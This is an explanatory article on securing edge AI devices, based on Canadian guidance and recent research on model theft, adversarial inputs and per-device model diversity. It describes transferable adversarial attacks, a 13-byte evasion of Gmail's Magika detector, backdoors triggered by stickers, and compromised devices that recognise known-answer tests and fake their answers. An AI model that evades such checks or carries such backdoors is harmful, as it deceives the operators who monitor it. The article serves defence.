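The Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on makers, but a device that met every requirement when it was sold can still be stolen, or thrown away with its cryptographic keys intact. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote its guidance, in effect since 15 July 2026, for organizations that develop, deploy or operate edge AI. The guidance is a baseline of recommended practice, with simpler steps for small organizations and more demanding ones for security specialists.

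### From purchase to scrap

The Centre groups its advice by theme, but most of it also follows the stages of a device's life. An operator first lists every device that uses AI, including those with simple if-then rules and those with AI features that a supplier added without much notice. For each device, the operator records what it does, whether it moves anything physical and what happens if it fails, then classes it as safety-critical, business-critical or operational.

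The next step is to list the software and AI models in each device. A software bill of materials names the programs and libraries, and a model bill of materials gives the version and origin of each model. If someone discovers a flaw in a runtime, an operator with up-to-date lists can search them for the affected controllers instead of opening every cabinet.

Before a device goes into service, it should get its own identity and short-lived credentials instead of any password built into the firmware. The Centre also wants devices to load only signed software, models, rules and configuration files. It gives the example of an attacker who raises the threshold of a safety alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch (psi), which would make the alarm useless without changing any of the model's weights.

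Where feasible, the operator should also tie each model's encryption to one device, so that a copied file does not work elsewhere. This does not help against a thief who extracts that device's key or reads the decrypted model from memory. Oesch and colleagues describe an alternative, a locked network that computes correctly only with a secret key held in the device. For one such design, researchers recovered information about the key from the locked model and its output scores, without reading the key directly.

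A running device should record the number of inferences, their confidence and the time they take, along with ordinary security events such as logins. A device that is offline can store these records and send them later. A failed integrity check requires immediate action, while a slow drift in confidence can wait for a review. For small organizations, the Centre suggests automatic quarantine when a device makes a new outbound connection or its processor suddenly becomes busy. That seems reasonable for a camera in a shop, but quarantining a device that controls machinery could do more harm than the intrusion itself.

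If a device is lost or stolen, the operator should wipe it remotely and revoke its access at once. Revocation is more dependable because it takes place on the operator's own server, whereas the wipe command can't reach a device that a thief keeps offline.

When a device is retired, the operator cancels its credentials and destroys its encryption keys. In highly sensitive cases, the Centre recommends physically destroying the storage as well. A device that stored its model unencrypted has no key to destroy, so the buyer has to ask about disposal before the purchase.

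### Four questions about a valve

The guidance ends with an exercise in which an operator picks one real device and answers four questions about it. Suppose the operator picks the controller on a factory's steam line. A small model predicts how much steam the machines will need, and the controller adjusts a valve to hold the pressure at 100 psi. The vessel at the end of the line can withstand 150 psi.

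1. **What does the device decide on its own?** It sets the position of the valve every second without asking anyone.
2. **What influences those decisions?** The pressure sensor, the flow meter, the model, the configuration file that contains the 100 psi target, and commands from the control room.
3. **What happens if it fails or someone takes it over?** A closed valve stops production. A valve stuck open could burst the vessel.
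4. **What fallback is there without the AI?** A spring closes the valve if the power or the control signal disappears, and a worker can turn it by hand.

The spring-return valves that the Centre recommends work well if the controller fails, but they may not help if an attacker takes it over. The controller is then still running and can keep sending a valid signal to open the valve, so the spring never acts.

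The factory therefore also needs a pressure switch, with its own sensor, that cuts the power to the valve at perhaps 130 psi. If the switch shared the controller's sensor, one false reading could defeat both. An alarm whose threshold is in the controller's configuration file is not a fallback, because whoever controls the device can change the threshold. The direction of the valve's spring also matters, since a valve that supplies cooling water should usually spring open when it loses power.

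The Centre also recommends using AI in industrial control only where its value clearly justifies the added risk. An ordinary controller that reacts to the pressure without predicting demand might waste a little steam. The factory should find out how much before deciding that it needs a model.

### How one device exposes the others

An operator with 2,000 such controllers has to consider that a thief who takes one apart may be able to log in to the rest if they share a password or key. Shared access can be dangerous even without a theft. Oesch and colleagues describe the 2021 breach of Verkada, a security camera company whose poor passwords and network controls let hackers reach 150,000 customer cameras.

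Shared flaws are harder to remove. A thief can spend months looking for a firmware bug in one controller, and if that bug lets an attacker skip the login, giving each device its own password does not protect the others.

The third thing the devices share is the model. Someone with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input will mislead it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers converted models from phone apps into a form that allowed this calculation. The resulting attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary methods that do not use the model's internals.

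Gmail, though not an edge device, shows the danger in a working service. It used a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had also published Magika with the same weights, so anyone could study an exact copy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public copy to alter malware so that Magika would misidentify it. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough in 90% of cases, and with Gmail's permission the researchers confirmed that such files could get past the whole system.

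Google then installed a version that the researchers had made harder to fool, and kept some of its details secret. Against this version, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Such details are hard to keep secret on an edge device, because every customer has a copy.

### Giving each device a different model

If the copies differ, an input that misleads one may not mislead the next. Suppose the maker of the two-pixel camera from the robustness example installs the original formula on half of the cameras and another on the rest. A positive score still means "pedestrian" and a negative one "cyclist":

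| Image (a, b) | Copy 1: 3a − 2b − 0.5 | Copy 2: 3a + 2b − 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5, pedestrian | 0.5, pedestrian |
| Altered to fool copy 1 (0.48, 0.52) | −0.1, cyclist | 0.38, pedestrian |
| Altered to fool copy 2 (0.48, 0.28) | 0.38, pedestrian | −0.1, cyclist |
| A different image (0.3, 0) | 0.4, pedestrian | −1.2, cyclist |

The two copies are equally hard to fool. Changing each pixel by 0.12 is enough for both, but the changes have to go in different directions. The last row shows the drawback of this difference: the copies now give different answers for an unaltered image, so at least one of them is wrong.

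*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports the general idea with a proof that, for simple models like these, how well an attack on one model works on another depends directly on how similar the models are. A small test with neural networks gave results consistent with this.

Two experiments from October 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, tested this on real image classifiers. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which makes a different copy of a model for each user without retraining it. VeilNN adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, splits and merges layers, and slightly changes the weights. Splitting a layer does not change a network's outputs, so the protection against misleading images has to come mainly from the changed weights.

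The researchers built misleading images on one copy and counted how often they fooled the others. When the alterations were moderate, the other copies resisted 49.19% of the attacks on average, with rates from 43.74% to 57.71% across five attack methods. Accuracy on normal images differed from the original's by an average of 3.29%.

They also tested adversarial training, a common defence in which a model learns from misleading images. It resisted none of the attacks that carried over, as expected, because every device still had the same model. Such training may make a misleading image harder to find, but it does not stop the thief from reusing one on other devices. Retraining the model separately for each device resisted about 44% of weak attacks and 30% of strong ones, while VeilNN resisted about 57% and 35%.

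An attacker could still mislead much of a fleet. At one of the moderate strengths, images built on a single captured copy fooled the other copies 45.51% of the time, so one altered image could mislead about 4,550 cameras in a fleet of 10,000. If an attacker could try five different images on the same camera, and each had an independent 45.51% chance, at least one would work about 95% of the time, though real attempts would not be fully independent. The researchers changed the pixels of digital images directly, so the results do not show how well a printed sign would work on a street.

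*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method called BMO. It treats each row of weights as an arrow and changes the arrow's direction but not its length. A row with the weights 3 and 4 has a length of 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding noise of 0.1 and −0.1 to the direction gives (0.7, 0.7), and restoring the length gives weights of about 3.54 and 3.54. BMO changes only the largest parts of each direction, and the maker needs to apply it only once per copy.

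On average, BMO's copies resisted 68.68% of the attacks, compared with 22.32% for the best existing defence in the test. Accuracy on normal images fell by about one percentage point, to 97.54%. The method still worked after the researchers reduced the models to 16-bit numbers, but they did not report results for the 8-bit integers that many edge devices use.

BMO's 68.68% does not show that it protects better than VeilNN, because the two tests counted successful attacks differently. The VeilNN test counted any wrong answer, whereas the main BMO test counted only the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted, which is harder to achieve. BMO's results also depended heavily on the images. Against one of the strongest attack methods, six types of network resisted between 62% and 90% of attacks on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that is more relevant to a camera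 maker, five of these types resisted between 39% and 62%.

Both methods depend on keeping the original model secret. With access to it, attackers fooled VeilNN's copies 80.03% of the time. BMO's copies resisted at most 45.99% of such attacks, even at the method's greatest strength. The server where the maker produces the copies is therefore a more valuable target than any camera.

An attacker might also recover the original model by comparing many stolen copies. BMO adds independent noise to weights that otherwise line up across copies, so averaging 100 copies would reduce the noise to roughly a tenth. VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to prevent this kind of comparison. Neither experiment measured how protection weakens as the number of captured devices rises from one to two, ten or 100, the test Oesch and colleagues recommend.

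*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) found that the success rate of attacks rose gradually as attackers combined more copies of a model. Those attackers could only query their copies and see the answers, so a thief who can read the weights might do better. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) proposes a defence against attackers who combine copies.

Different models also take more work to test. If testing one copy takes a minute, testing 100,000 copies takes 69 days on one machine or about 17 hours on 100 machines, and the maker has to repeat the tests after every update. For a cheap camera, a maker may prefer to produce 20 versions of the model and accept that a thief with one camera can mislead a twentieth of the fleet almost at will.

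### Limiting what a stolen device is worth

Oesch and colleagues assume that a determined attacker will extract something from a captured device. They propose several other measures to limit the damage, each with its own weakness.

**Separate credentials** let an operator shut out a single stolen device. They work best if each device also has as little authority as possible, so no device should hold a key that can sign updates for the fleet. Separate credentials don't protect against a bug that all the devices share.

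**A manifest** is a signed list of what a device should be running. It covers the model, the preprocessing, the runtime, the accelerator's configuration and the permitted versions. Preprocessing belongs on the list because an attacker can leave the model alone and change the images that reach it. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, this attack worked on 81.56% of 320 phone apps.

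A signature alone does not stop an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw, because the maker signed that version too. Rollback protection prevents this with a version number that can only increase. A device on version 7 rejects version 5, even though its signature is genuine. If version 7 is faulty, the maker has to reissue version 6 as version 8. A manifest also does not protect a device if the approved model itself contains a backdoor.

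**Test inputs with known answers** can catch some problems that a manifest misses. The operator occasionally sends the device a few inputs and checks whether it gives the expected outputs. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) explains that only some of a network's weights affect the answer to any one input, so a change to the others goes unnoticed. It describes a way to choose a small set of inputs that together involve as many weights as possible.

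*TamperNN* (2019) instead looks for inputs whose answers change easily. One of its methods makes tiny random changes to all the weights and keeps the inputs whose labels change. In the two-pixel camera example, suppose an attacker changes the first weight in copy 1 from 3 to 2.9. For the original image (0.6, 0.4), the score falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and the answer stays the same. For the image (0.5, 0.485), whose score starts closer to zero, the score falls from 0.03 to −0.02 and the answer changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist".

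The answers to such sensitive inputs can also change because of harmless differences between machines, like those that Michelson and colleagues found, so the operator needs a separate list of expected answers for each type of device. If each device also has its own version of the model, the operator needs a list for every version.

Known-answer tests are the main defence against a backdoor in an approved model, but they can easily miss one. If a particular sticker triggers the backdoor, the device will pass every test that does not include the sticker. A compromised device might also recognize the tests and answer only those correctly. Once thieves have the model, they can calculate the expected answers.

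**Fingerprints** are small differences that the maker builds into each copy of a model so that the operator can trace a leaked copy to its device and investigate that device. This works only if the fingerprints survive further training and the thief has not compared several copies to find and remove them. Fingerprints do not stop anyone from using a stolen model in private.

**Revocation** cuts a device off from future updates, keys and services, but it cannot take back weights that someone has already extracted. If weights have been extracted, the operator has to replace the model on the rest of the fleet, and devices that are often offline will receive the new one last.

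### A hundred false alarms a day

All this monitoring produces alarms, and most of them may be false. Suppose an operator has 100,000 devices, of which attackers have compromised 10. A daily check catches 99% of the compromised devices and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only about one alarm in 11 is real, even though the check seems very accurate. If the operator automatically quarantines every flagged device, about 100 healthy devices go out of service each day. Each device would be quarantined by mistake about once every 1,000 days, which is a nuisance for a doorbell camera but unacceptable for a heart monitor.

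A further check on the flagged devices helps a great deal if its errors have different causes from those of the original check. With the same error rates as the original, it would leave about 10 true alarms and one false alarm every 10 days. Repeating the original check may not help, because a healthy camera with a dirty lens will probably fail it again. It is better to request a remote attestation report from a camera that has given wrong answers, since dirt on the lens does not change the software.

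The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what the alarm triggers. False alarms can be frequent if they only put a device on a technician's list, but should be very rare if they shut the device down.

### When the device is out of reach

A device may lose contact before the operator can check it. The Centre advises that local protections should keep working without the cloud. Oesch and colleagues add that the operator must decide beforehand what an unverified device may continue to do, which they list as an open research problem.

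Switching off is the worst response for a heart monitor that might be compromised, because it might still detect a dangerous rhythm if left on. It could keep measuring and sounding its local alarm, and alert the patient that its readings need confirmation. Meanwhile, it should block new software and remote changes to its alarm limits, because an attacker would want to make those changes. If the monitor also controls a treatment device, such as a drug pump, it should fall back to a fixed dose or a safe stop that a doctor chose in advance.

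A drone that loses contact cannot just stop in the air. A crop-spraying drone could close its spray valve at once, since leaving a field half sprayed does no harm, and then fly to a landing place that its operator chose before take-off. It might continue a harmless task, such as taking photographs, for a few minutes in case the signal returns.

A landing rule may also let a thief who can block the radio signal make the drone land in a predictable place, then carry it away and extract its model. Flying home avoids this, but the drone needs enough battery and a trustworthy position, and the attacker may be interfering with the navigation signal as well. For a drone above a crowd, a safe landing matters more than the secrecy of the model, but a military operator might decide differently over enemy territory.

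The Centre also calls for override controls that work regardless of what the AI does, and for regular tests of them. On a drone, this means the circuit that cuts the motors or takes over the steering should not depend on the computer that runs the model.

### Evidence behind the advice

Researchers have studied some of these problems much more than others. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found many defences against model theft but none against misleading inputs. It covers 71 works, apparently 10 earlier surveys and 61 studies, of which 17 are on attacks and 44 on defences. Of the 44 defences, 27 (61%) address theft of models and other intellectual property, although the review's abstract gives the share as half and its conclusion as around two thirds.

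One likely reason for the imbalance is that makers lose money when their models are stolen, while a misled camera mostly harms other people. The search method may also have contributed, because the query for defence papers included terms such as "obfuscation", "model protection" and "differential privacy", but not "robustness" or "adversarial". It would have missed a paper on robust training for small devices that used none of the query's defence terms. The review also stops at the end of 2025, so it does not include VeilNN or BMO, which directly try to fill the gap.

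Experiments therefore support giving devices different models, but those experiments used only image classifiers. Experiments also support known-answer tests for finding altered weights, though not on devices that detect the tests and fake the answers. The attacks on phone apps are good evidence of the problem that signed preprocessing is meant to solve. The argument that signing solves it is based on how signatures work, and it assumes that the device checks them every time.

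Most of the Canadian guidance is expert judgement, and the Centre reports no experiments of its own. This matters little for the inventory, the separate credentials or the spring on the valve, which follow ordinary security and engineering practice and would be sensible even if the device had no AI. It matters more for automatic quarantine, because a badly chosen threshold can disable healthy devices. An operator can easily test such a rule by logging its decisions for a month without acting on them, then counting the healthy devices it would have cut off.
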